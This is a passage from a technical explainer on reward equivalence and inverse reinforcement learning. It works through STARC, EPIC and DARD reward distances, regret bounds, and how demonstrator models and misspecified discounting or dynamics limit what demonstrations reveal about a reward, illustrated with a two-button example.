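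The inequality gives a way to construct an equivalent reward. We can choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that their values equal $\psi(s)$, and set the rewards of all other actions so that their values are anything below $\psi(s)$. In the two-button example, suppose we choose 4 for Start, 20 for A and 0 for B. The reward for each step must then be 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 in A and 0 in B. The reward for Left must be 4 − 0.9 × 20 = −14, and the reward for Right can be anything below 4. If the reward for Right is 3, Left is worth 4 and Right is worth 3, so the agent still presses Left.

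At least one action in each state reaches equality, so $\psi(s)$ is the maximum of the left-hand side over the actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for $R_2$, and its only solution is the optimal value function of $R_2$. So $\psi$ is that function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions of $R_2$. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of $R_2$ can serve as $\psi$, so the recipe produces every reward with the same optimal policies.

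It doesn't preserve how much better the best action is. Left is now better than Right by 1, down from 7, so a soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$ would press Left about 73% of the time instead of 99.9%.

The table lists what each reward change preserves in the environment where someone checked it, and what it still preserves if the dynamics change but the discount factor stays the same. "No" means there is no general guarantee.

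| Change of reward | Optimal policies | Soft-optimal policy | Policy order | The same under other dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, all three |
| Positive scaling | Yes | Only if $\alpha$ is scaled too | Yes | Yes, as here |
| Successor-state redistribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any change to outcomes with probability 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any change in unreachable states | In reachable states | In reachable states | Yes | No |
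| Optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | No | No | No |

Redistribution fails under other dynamics because the average reward depends on the transition probabilities. If someone repairs the jammed button, Left earns an extra 1 on every press.

### Why the list is complete for the policy order

Skalse and Abate proved that if every state is reachable, two rewards have the same policy order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and positive scaling. The easiest way to understand this theorem is to describe a policy by how often each transition occurs under it, discounting later occurrences:

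$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s').$$

This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that transition and adding up the results gives the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\, R(s,a,s').$$

The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights.

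In the two-button example, take a policy that presses Left with probability $p$. Its entries are $p$ for pressing Left, $1-p$ for pressing Right, $9p$ for steps in A and $9(1-p)$ for steps in B. With the true payments of 0, 2, 1 and 0, the return is $2(1-p) + 9p = 2 + 7p$, as in the first section.

As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, these four numbers move along a straight line in the direction $(1, -1, 9, -9)$. Replacing the true reward with the second reward changes the four reward values by $(9, 0, -1, 0)$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 9 − 9 = 0, so the change is perpendicular to the line. Moving along the line from one policy to another therefore changes the return by the same amount under both rewards.

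With more states and actions, the occupancy measures fill a flat-sided solid instead of a line. Each reward defines a direction, and a policy ranks higher the further its occupancy measure lies in that direction. Any part of the reward at right angles to the solid adds the same amount to every policy's return.

To show that there are no further harmless changes, Skalse and Abate count dimensions. Let $|S|$ be the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, with all actions available everywhere. A reward function has $|S||A||S|$ entries. A policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. When every state is reachable, any two policies that give every action some probability have different occupancy measures, and the solid has exactly $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions too. The number of dimensions left over for changes at right angles to it is

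$$|S||A||S| - |S|(|A|-1) = \underbrace{|S|}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{|S||A|(|S|-1)}_{\text{redistribution}}.$$

Shaping contributes one dimension for each state's potential, and redistribution contributes the rest of the available dimensions. The two overlap only in the change that does nothing. Scaling completes the list because two linear functions that rank the solid's points the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. In the two-button example, the four payments give four dimensions. Removing the one along the line leaves three, and the potentials of the three states account for all of them.

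The reachability assumption is needed because an unreachable state's entries are 0 for every policy. Changing its rewards at random would therefore keep the policy order without being a case of shaping, redistribution or scaling. Deleting unreachable states before running a test avoids this problem. If two rewards then have the same policy order for one starting distribution that makes every remaining state reachable, they have the same order for all such distributions.

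Shaping and positive scaling together apply a positive affine transformation to the return of each run. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found that utilities can be transformed in the same way without changing the preferences they represent. Skalse and Abate show that if an agent could choose any gamble over runs, shaping and scaling would be the only reward changes that always preserve its preferences. But a policy can't produce every gamble, because it controls the action and not the outcome, so redistribution also preserves the agent's preferences over policies.

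### Comparing the best actions

Testing for equivalence requires two rewards that can both be evaluated, such as an original and an edited version. It can't reveal an unknown true reward. For someone who only cares about optimal policies, the test is simple:

1. Compute the optimal action-values $Q^\star$ for both rewards in the same environment, for example by value iteration.
2. In each state, list the actions whose value equals the maximum. Treat values that differ by less than the solver's error as ties.
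3. Compare the lists. If they match in every state, the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

The list at Start contains only Left under both the true reward and the second reward, so these two rewards pass. The reward of zero everywhere fails because its list contains both buttons.

The two lists do not have to match if the goal is only to deploy an optimal policy. If every action on the new reward's list is also on the original reward's list, any optimal policy for the new reward has zero regret under the original. The reverse containment is not enough. For example, every action is optimal under the zero reward, so its list contains the original reward's list, but an optimal policy for the zero reward can take actions that are suboptimal under the original.

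A match also doesn't show how much better the optimal action is under the new reward. A reward that made Left better than Right by only 0.001 would pass the test, but an optimiser with slightly inaccurate value estimates could choose Right, which has a regret of 7 under the true reward. If training is expected to stop short of the optimum, it is better to test the policy order.

### Comparing canonical forms

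Testing the policy order doesn't require solving either task. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reduce each reward to a canonical form, a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose any policy $\pi$, for example one that picks actions uniformly at random, and use it for both rewards.
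2. Compute the policy's value function $V^\pi$ under each reward.
3. For every state and action, compute
$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s).$$
4. Compare the two lists of numbers. The rewards have the same policy order if the lists are identical or if one is a positive multiple of the other.

The number $c(s,a)$ is how much more the agent earns by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ throughout. If both lists are all zeros, then under each reward all policies earn the same amount, so the orders agree trivially. If only one list is all zeros, the orders disagree.

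The procedure works because step 3 only shapes the reward, using $V^\pi$ as the potential, and redistributes it by averaging over the next state. Neither change affects the policy order, so the canonical form has the same order as the original reward. Shaping the original reward with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi$ by exactly $\Phi$, so the two effects cancel. All equivalent rewards therefore have the same canonical form, up to scale.

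Under the uniform policy, the true reward gives Start a value of (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, A a value of 10 and B a value of 0. The canonical form is 0 + 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 for Left and 2 + 0 − 5.5 = −3.5 for Right. The second reward also gives Start a value of 5.5 but gives A a value of 0, so Left scores 9 + 0 − 5.5 = 3.5. The single action in each of A and B scores 0 under both rewards.

Swapping the buttons' destinations makes Left lead to B and Right lead to A, but leaves the reward for pressing each button unchanged. Under the true reward, Left is then worth 0 and Right is worth 2 + 9 = 11. The second reward is zero in both A and B, so the swap doesn't change either button's value under it.

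| | True reward (Left, Right) | Second reward (Left, Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original destinations | 3.5, −3.5 | 3.5, −3.5 |
| Swapped destinations | −5.5, 5.5 | 3.5, −3.5 |

In the original environment, the lists are identical. After the swap, they point in exactly opposite directions, so the second reward reverses the ranking of all the policies. This happens because the second reward is given for pressing the button rather than for being in A.

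If the lists match in length as well as direction, the rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they also have the same soft-optimal policy for every $\alpha$. Halving the second reward gives the list 1.75 and −1.75, which has the same direction but half the length, so the soft-optimal policy changes while the optimal policies stay the same.

The choice of policy changes the numbers but not the conclusion, as long as both rewards are evaluated with the same policy. With a policy that always presses Left, both rewards give 0 and −7 in the original environment. Using a different policy for each reward, such as the optimal policy of each, causes errors. After the swap, this would give −11 and 0 for the true reward and 0 and −7 for the second. These lists are at right angles, so comparing them would not show that the orders are exactly reversed.

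The value function must also come from the environment under test. An appendix to *STARC* suggests using a different environment to make the computation easier, but this fails in the two-button example. Suppose a copy of the true reward differs only in giving 100 if Left leads to B, which never happens with the original destinations. If someone computes the uniform policy's values with the destinations swapped and then runs step 3 with the original destinations, the true reward gives 3.5 and −3.5, but the copy gives −46.5 and −53.5. The test would then classify the two rewards as different, even though they agree on everything that can happen.

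### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Learned rewards will rarely pass an exact test, so in practice we need to know how much the difference matters. The ordinary distance between the two lists of reward values is a poor guide to this. The true reward and the second reward are about 9.1 apart, yet they rank the policies in the same order. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that are less than 0.05 apart but rank the policies in opposite orders.

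STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". A STARC distance first puts both rewards in canonical form, then divides each by its length, and only then measures how far apart they are. Its inventors allow different choices for the canonical form, the measure of length and the final distance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1:

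$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

The canonical form $c(R)$ is the shortest reward that differs from $R$ only by shaping and redistribution. The bars denote Euclidean length, and a canonical form of zero stays at zero. The distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they order policies the same way, and 1 when their canonical forms point in opposite directions.

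The original two-button example allows only two directions, so the distance between two rewards there is 0 or 1, or 0.5 if just one of them makes the buttons equally good. The three-button example from the first section allows other distances. Left, Middle and Right are worth 9, 5 and 2 under one reward and 9, 1 and 2 under the other. The canonical forms under the uniform policy are (3.67, −0.33, −3.33) and (5, −3, −2), and the formula gives a distance of about 0.27.

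Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from both sides. Suppose an optimiser that uses $R_2$ replaces a policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ ranks at least as high. Measured by $R_1$, the loss is then at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The lower bound says that there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least

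$$L \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

$U$ and $L$ are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen STARC distance, but not on the two rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. Skalse and colleagues also show that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

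The theorems guarantee only that the constants exist, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of at most 10%. In the worst case for the three-button example, the optimiser starts with a policy that presses Middle seven times in eight and Left otherwise. This policy earns 5.5 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Always pressing Right earns 2 under both. Because the two policies earn the same under the second reward, an optimiser that uses it could switch to always pressing Right and lose 3.5 under the first reward, which is half of the range of 7, at a distance of only 0.27.

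However, both rewards make Left the best button, so an optimiser that reaches the optimum loses nothing. STARC distances account for every change of policy, including many that a good optimiser would never make. A large distance is therefore a reason to check whether the rewards agree on the best actions before rejecting one.

### What EPIC and DARD miss

Two older distances are still worth knowing because STARC builds on them. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020. It removes shaping with the formula

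$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over the states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over random transitions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

EPIC was designed to calculate distance without using the dynamics, so that it can compare rewards when nobody knows the environment in which the agent will work. As a result, it doesn't remove redistribution, and it counts impossible transitions as much as any others. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have the same policy order but a positive EPIC distance, so EPIC gives no lower bound on regret.

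The opposite error, a small distance between rewards that disagree, is more dangerous. If two rewards rank the buttons in opposite ways, but both have a million added for the impossible case in which Left leads to B, this shared number dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance falls almost to 0. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret, but the bound grows with the size of the reward function, which here is about a million. Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful bound should compare the loss with the difference between the best and worst policies, and prove that EPIC gives no such bound in any environment.

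DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), introduced by Wulfe and colleagues in 2022, uses the real dynamics to choose which next states to average over. It also removes only shaping, and impossible transitions can still affect it. In one counterexample, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition but favour opposite actions on the impossible ones. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound, and the reward that DARD computes in its first step may rank policies differently from the original.

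The 2023 STARC paper compared the three approaches on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. It computed distances for 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret of optimising one reward when the other was the true one. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance based on the uniform policy, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, with all three using Euclidean length.

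The experiment tested 223 distances, and the choice of norm also affected the results. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's formula to 0.052. Eight of the ten best distances used the full canonical form. The other two removed only shaping but gave impossible transitions no weight, which may have much the same effect.

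STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD was consistent but moderate, and small random environments may not resemble real tasks. Skalse and colleagues call the evidence on which version works best indicative but not conclusive. The two bounds are the stronger argument for STARC, because a good average correlation wouldn't rule out a case like the shared million.

In large environments, nobody can compute canonical forms exactly. The usual substitute is to train a neural network to predict $V^\pi$ for a fixed policy and to estimate the averages from sampled transitions, which requires only a simulator. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, with a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 2. They compared the task's reward with four others:

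| Compared with the task's reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with an extra, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The task's reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimates put the four rewards in the expected order, but the first should have been 0 and the last 2. Skalse and colleagues suspect the overestimates arise because the method sums absolute differences, so errors can't cancel. An estimate of 0.9 could therefore mean two rewards are equivalent or that they differ a good deal. A sensible control is to shape one of the rewards with a random potential and measure the distance between the shaped reward and the original. Only estimates clearly above that baseline are evidence of a real difference.

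## Working out what demonstrations leave undetermined

Someone who learns a reward from demonstrations can't compare it with the demonstrator's reward, because they have only a record of what the demonstrator did. To infer a reward from that record, they must assume a rule for how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. This assumption determines how much they can learn about the reward, even from unlimited data.

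### Three models of the demonstrator

An optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes suboptimal actions, but takes worse ones less often. It takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q^\star$ is the optimal action-value and $1/\alpha$ is the inverse temperature. A soft-optimal demonstrator uses $Q_{\text{soft}}$ in place of $Q^\star$, so its choices also reflect the entropy bonus it expects to collect later.

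Skalse and colleagues worked out what each policy reveals and which changes of reward it leaves open:

| Demonstrator | What the policy reveals | Changes of reward that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action sometimes | Which actions are best in each state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational | How much better one action is than another | Potential shaping and successor-state redistribution |
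| Soft-optimal | The same, measured in soft values | Potential shaping and successor-state redistribution |

Noisy demonstrators reveal more because their mistakes have a pattern. For either noisy model,

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

is the difference in value between actions $a$ and $b$. In the two-button example with $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities are 0.99909 for Left and 0.00091 for Right, which give back the difference of 7. An optimal demonstrator's presses would not reveal it.

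The two noisy models leave the same kinds of reward change undetermined, but assuming one rather than the other can lead to opposite conclusions from the same record. Suppose B has three buttons instead of one, each giving 0 and leading back to B. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ still presses Left 99.9% of the time. A soft-optimal one gets a bonus of $\log 3$, about 1.1, for every step it presses at random in B. This makes B worth 11 and Right worth 2 + 9.9 = 11.9, so the demonstrator presses Right about 95% of the time. An observer who took this demonstrator to be Boltzmann-rational would conclude that Right earns more reward than Left. Optimising the inferred reward would then incur the full regret of 7.

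### The rewards behind a soft-optimal policy

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the remaining rewards have a simple formula. The policy satisfies $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. Writing out $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and rearranging gives

$$\bar R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V_{\text{soft}}(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s').$$

An observer who has seen enough behaviour knows everything on the right except $V_{\text{soft}}$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function $v$ of the state can take its place:

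$$\bar R_v(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and all of these rewards have $\pi$ as their soft-optimal policy.

To check this, suppose $v$ is the soft value function of $\bar R_v$. Adding the discounted next value to the reward cancels the last term, so action $a$ has the soft value $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The soft value of the state is then

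$$\alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\alpha} = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. Subtracting $v(s)$ from the action's soft value leaves $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which gives back the observed policy.

The terms containing $v$ are potential shaping with potential $-v$, averaged over next states. The set therefore consists of the log-policy and all its shaped versions, with one free number per state. (If rewards may also depend on the next state, redistribution enlarges it further.)

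In the two-button example with $\alpha = 1$, the log-probabilities are −0.0009 for Left and −7.0009 for Right. They are 0 in A and B, where the agent has only one action. Three choices of $v$ give three rewards:

| | True reward | Second reward | Log-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ at Start, A, B | 9.0009, 10, 0 | 9.0009, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pressing Left | 0 | 9 | −0.0009 |
| Pressing Right | 2 | 2 | −7.0009 |
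| Each step in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we set $v$ to zero, the reward is just the log-policy. Anyone who optimises it in this environment presses Left and loses nothing. But A, which is worth 10 under the true reward, is now worth 0, and the preference for Left comes entirely from a penalty of about 7 for pressing Right. If we read the log-policy as a description of what the demonstrator wants, it suggests that they dislike pressing Right and don't care where Left leads.

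Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly make nearly this choice. These methods give each run a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that $v$ is constant and the demonstrator is therefore myopic. They are right if a method normalises the probabilities one action at a time. If it normalises over whole runs, the probability of pressing Left also includes the weight of everything that can follow in A, so the method assumes a demonstrator who looks ahead.

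A deadline can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator has a fixed number of steps, the reward does not change over time, and the observer knows the reward for the final state. The choice on the last step does not depend on any unknown future rewards, so it lets the observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this determines the reward up to a constant. One condition is that every state must be reachable in the same number of steps. The two-button example does not meet it because the agent never returns to Start. Watching the demonstrator under a second discount factor or second dynamics can also determine $v$ up to a constant.

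### What recorded runs add to the ambiguity

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's whole policy. Recorded runs show that policy only in the states the demonstrator visits. A noisy demonstrator sometimes takes every action, so it eventually visits every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues show that the only additional rewards these runs leave undetermined are those of unreachable transitions.

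An optimal demonstrator leaves more open. In the two-button example it never visits B, so no run shows what happens there. The rewards in B are still not entirely free, because Right must remain worse than Left:

$$r_R + 9r_B < r_L + 9r_A.$$

If Right gives 2 and Left is worth 9, each step in B must give less than about 0.78. A reward of 100 per step in B also fits the runs if pressing Right gives −900. In general, rewards in unvisited states can vary widely, as long as the rewards for the actions leading there offset them enough that entering those states doesn't become attractive.

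Finite data add sampling error. Cao and colleagues estimate the probability of an action in a state as the share of visits to that state on which the demonstrator takes the action. One long run is enough if the demonstrator can get from every state to every other. In the two-button example, the observer needs many runs because each run has only one press.

Suppose the observer records 1,000 presses with $\alpha = 1$. The chance that none of them is Right is 40%, and the estimated difference between the buttons is then infinite. With one Right the estimate is 6.9, and with three it is 5.8. A standard error of about 0.1 requires roughly 100 presses of Right, or about 110,000 presses in all. A demonstrator with $\alpha = 7$ presses Right 27% of the time, so 1,000 presses give a standard error of about 0.5. A demonstrator who makes more mistakes can therefore be more informative, as long as the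 observer knows $\alpha$.

### Estimating the whole set

Instead of picking one reward with a heuristic, as Ng and Russell did, a learner can estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the data, and postpone the choice. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for an optimal expert who acts for $H$ steps without discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A reward belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

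$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[V_{h+1}(S')\big] - c_h(s,a),$$

where $h$ is the step, $V$ is any function that is zero after the last step, and $c_h(s,a)$ is 0 for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others.

This resembles the formula for soft-optimal demonstrators, with an unknown penalty in place of the log-probability. The penalty can be 0, which makes an unused action as good as the expert's, so the set still includes the zero reward.

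Metelli and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to estimate this set when the learner doesn't know the dynamics but can try any action in any state. They require every reward in the true set to have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry, and vice versa. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, succeeding with probability $1-\delta$ takes on the order of

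$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

samples. They proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, and that sampling everything equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

Their lower bound includes explicit constants, so we can calculate it for specific cases. With fixed dynamics, 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, some environments require nearly 700,000 samples on average. With 1,000 states, the number rises to about 63 million. These samples are needed only to learn the dynamics, because the calculation assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy.

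Restricting which rewards count as compatible with the demonstrations makes the set of compatible rewards smaller, but can make it harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues show this for three common restrictions: rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that stay the same over time, and rewards that make the expert's action better by a minimum margin. In one example, the expert's action leads to a particular state with probability slightly above a half, and the learner estimates that probability as slightly below a half. If rewards depend only on the state, this error can reverse which of two states the expert seems to prefer. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. Without the restriction, a small error in the dynamics causes only a small error in the set.

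If the expert's policy is also unknown, the learner must estimate the feasible set from demonstrations, and the number needed can be very large. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show this in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* for environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, a structure that often lets algorithms cope with huge state spaces. The number of expert samples required still grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert never randomises and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

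Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose a smaller task. Given a candidate reward, the learner estimates how far the expert falls short of the best policy under that reward and accepts the candidate if the shortfall is small. In the linear environments, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The method suits someone who already has a few candidates and wants to reject the bad ones. It can't reject the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it.

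### When the assumed demonstrator is wrong

People fit none of the three models exactly, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data simulated with these models, so the important question is which errors in the model do harm.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature infers rewards with the wrong scale, but they still rank all policies correctly. For example, if the observer assumes $\alpha = 7$ for a demonstrator whose $\alpha$ is 1, the inferred difference between the buttons is 49 instead of 7. The scale matters if someone later adds another reward to the learned one. A penalty of 10 for pressing Left should make the agent switch to Right, since 10 is more than the true difference of 7, but with the inflated rewards the agent still presses Left.

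Skalse and Abate prove that if the learned reward must preserve the whole policy order, a wrong temperature is the only error that is safe under both noisy models. If only the optimal policies matter, the observer can assume Boltzmann rationality for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The soft-optimal demonstrator who preferred B's three buttons violates this condition, because it usually pressed the button with less reward. If the observer assumes an optimal demonstrator instead, no error in the model is safe in general.

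A wrong discount factor can do much more damage than a wrong temperature. Suppose the demonstrator and the agent trained on the learned reward both use 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer then multiplies the reward for each step in A or B by 0.89/0.11, about 8.09, instead of 9. One reward that fits the behaviour gives 87.9 for Left, −10 for each step in A, and 0 for everything else. The observer calculates that Left is better by 87.9 − 80.9 = 7, which matches the data. The agent calculates 87.9 − 90 = −2.1 and presses Right.

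In a companion paper, Skalse and Abate compare the learned reward with the true one using a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They show that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds for all three models wherever actions affect what happens next.

The same is true of wrong dynamics. Suppose the Left button jams 11% of the time, sending the agent to B, but the observer assumes 10%. The learned reward could include −1,000 for a jam and about 111 for a normal press. These average to zero under the observer's assumption, so they don't affect the fit. At the true jam rate, they lower the value of Left by about 11, enough to make Right look better. Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state doesn't remove the problem, because the arbitrary function $v$ also enters the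 formula through the dynamics.

These worst-case results require large rewards that almost cancel. With an assumed discount factor of 0.89, the best button changes only if the reward for a step in A is at least 7.7 lower than for a step in B. With 0.899, the gap must be about 71. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore rule out these reversals when the error is small enough. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but point out that the true reward must also satisfy the restriction.

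Even with the right discount factor and dynamics, a small error in the observed policy can reverse how the learned reward ranks policies. A demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ presses Left 50.25% of the time if Left is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if Right is better by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the order. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. The weakness matters most when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. In the original two-button example, the observed share of Left would have to fall from 99.9% to below 50% before the order reversed.

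### Inconsistent people and people who are still learning

All three models assume exponential discounting, where the discount factor is constant. Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls quickly at first and slowly later. People who discount this way can change their minds as an event approaches.

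*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, enjoying the benefits gives 30 and going home gives 0. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

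The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. The same reward produces all three behaviours, so an observer who assumes the wrong type can draw a false conclusion. For example, an observer who assumes the naive person is an optimal agent with exponential discounting must conclude that buying a membership is at least as pleasant as going home, although the true reward for buying one is −1.

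Even when we know a person's type and exact discounting, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward up to an adjusted form of potential shaping, which lowers the value of all actions in a state by the same amount. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same person's behaviour in the same environment, but it matters if we want to help the person by computing what they would do with consistent, exponential discounting. In almost every environment where episodes must end, some reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives a different optimal policy from the true reward. The theorem's one general exception is a discount factor equal to the person's own weight for a one-step delay, and even then the problem occurs in some environments.

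Demonstrators may also be learning what they like while someone watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In the paper's model, the learner sees the reward of each action, but the observer sees only the actions.

The first assumption is only that the learner's average regret per step goes to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one. But the observer can't learn how much better that action is. A learner who always takes the same action has no regret whether only that action is rewarding or all actions are equally rewarding. So whatever the observer predicts, its average error in the size of the rewards can stay above a fixed amount forever.

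The observer does better if the learner is Boltzmann-rational and its value estimates approach the true values. The observer can then measure how often the learner takes each action, as a share of all its choices, and convert the logarithms of those shares into values. The learner's early experiments distort the shares, but the distortion shrinks as it makes more choices. Suppose a learner in the two-button example splits its first 100 presses evenly and then presses Left with probability 0.99909. The true difference in value between the buttons is 7, and the observer's estimate of it would typically be about 2.9 after 1,000 presses, 5.1 after 10,000 and 6.6 after 100,000.

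Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero in this way if no action becomes too rare, and their bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer. The method also assumes the observer knows the learner's temperature. In environments with several states, it recovers only the differences between action-values within a state, so the function $v$ is as undetermined as it was for a demonstrator who had nothing left to learn.

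### Can behaviour alone separate reward from irrationality?

Every assumed model of behaviour is wrong to some degree, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that learning the model from behaviour along with the reward fails. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, if a learner infers a reward and a behavioural model together from a single stream of data and prefers the pair that is simplest overall, it always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the data without capturing what the person wants.

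The two-button example shows how this happens. At least three pairs explain an agent that always presses Left:

| Reward | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| The true reward | It maximises its return |
| The true reward with every sign reversed | It minimises its return |
| Zero everywhere | It presses Left out of habit |

With the signs reversed, Left is worth −9 and Right −2, so an agent that minimises its return presses Left. All three pairs predict the same behaviour in this environment, so more data from it can't separate them. Preferring simpler pairs doesn't help either, because reversing the signs in both columns barely lengthens the description, and the habit pair is simpler than the true one.

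One reply is that the argument applies only to a single stream of data. We could watch a person on tasks whose reward we know, such as games played for money, learn a model of their mistakes, and use that model on tasks whose reward we don't know. This works only if the person makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets of tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested learning the model and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

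Another reply is that a weak assumption about people may be enough. Suppose we assume only that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often, and we see Left 99.9% of the time. We can then rule out the reversed reward and the zero reward. Only rewards that favour Left remain, and any of them is good enough for choosing a button in this environment.

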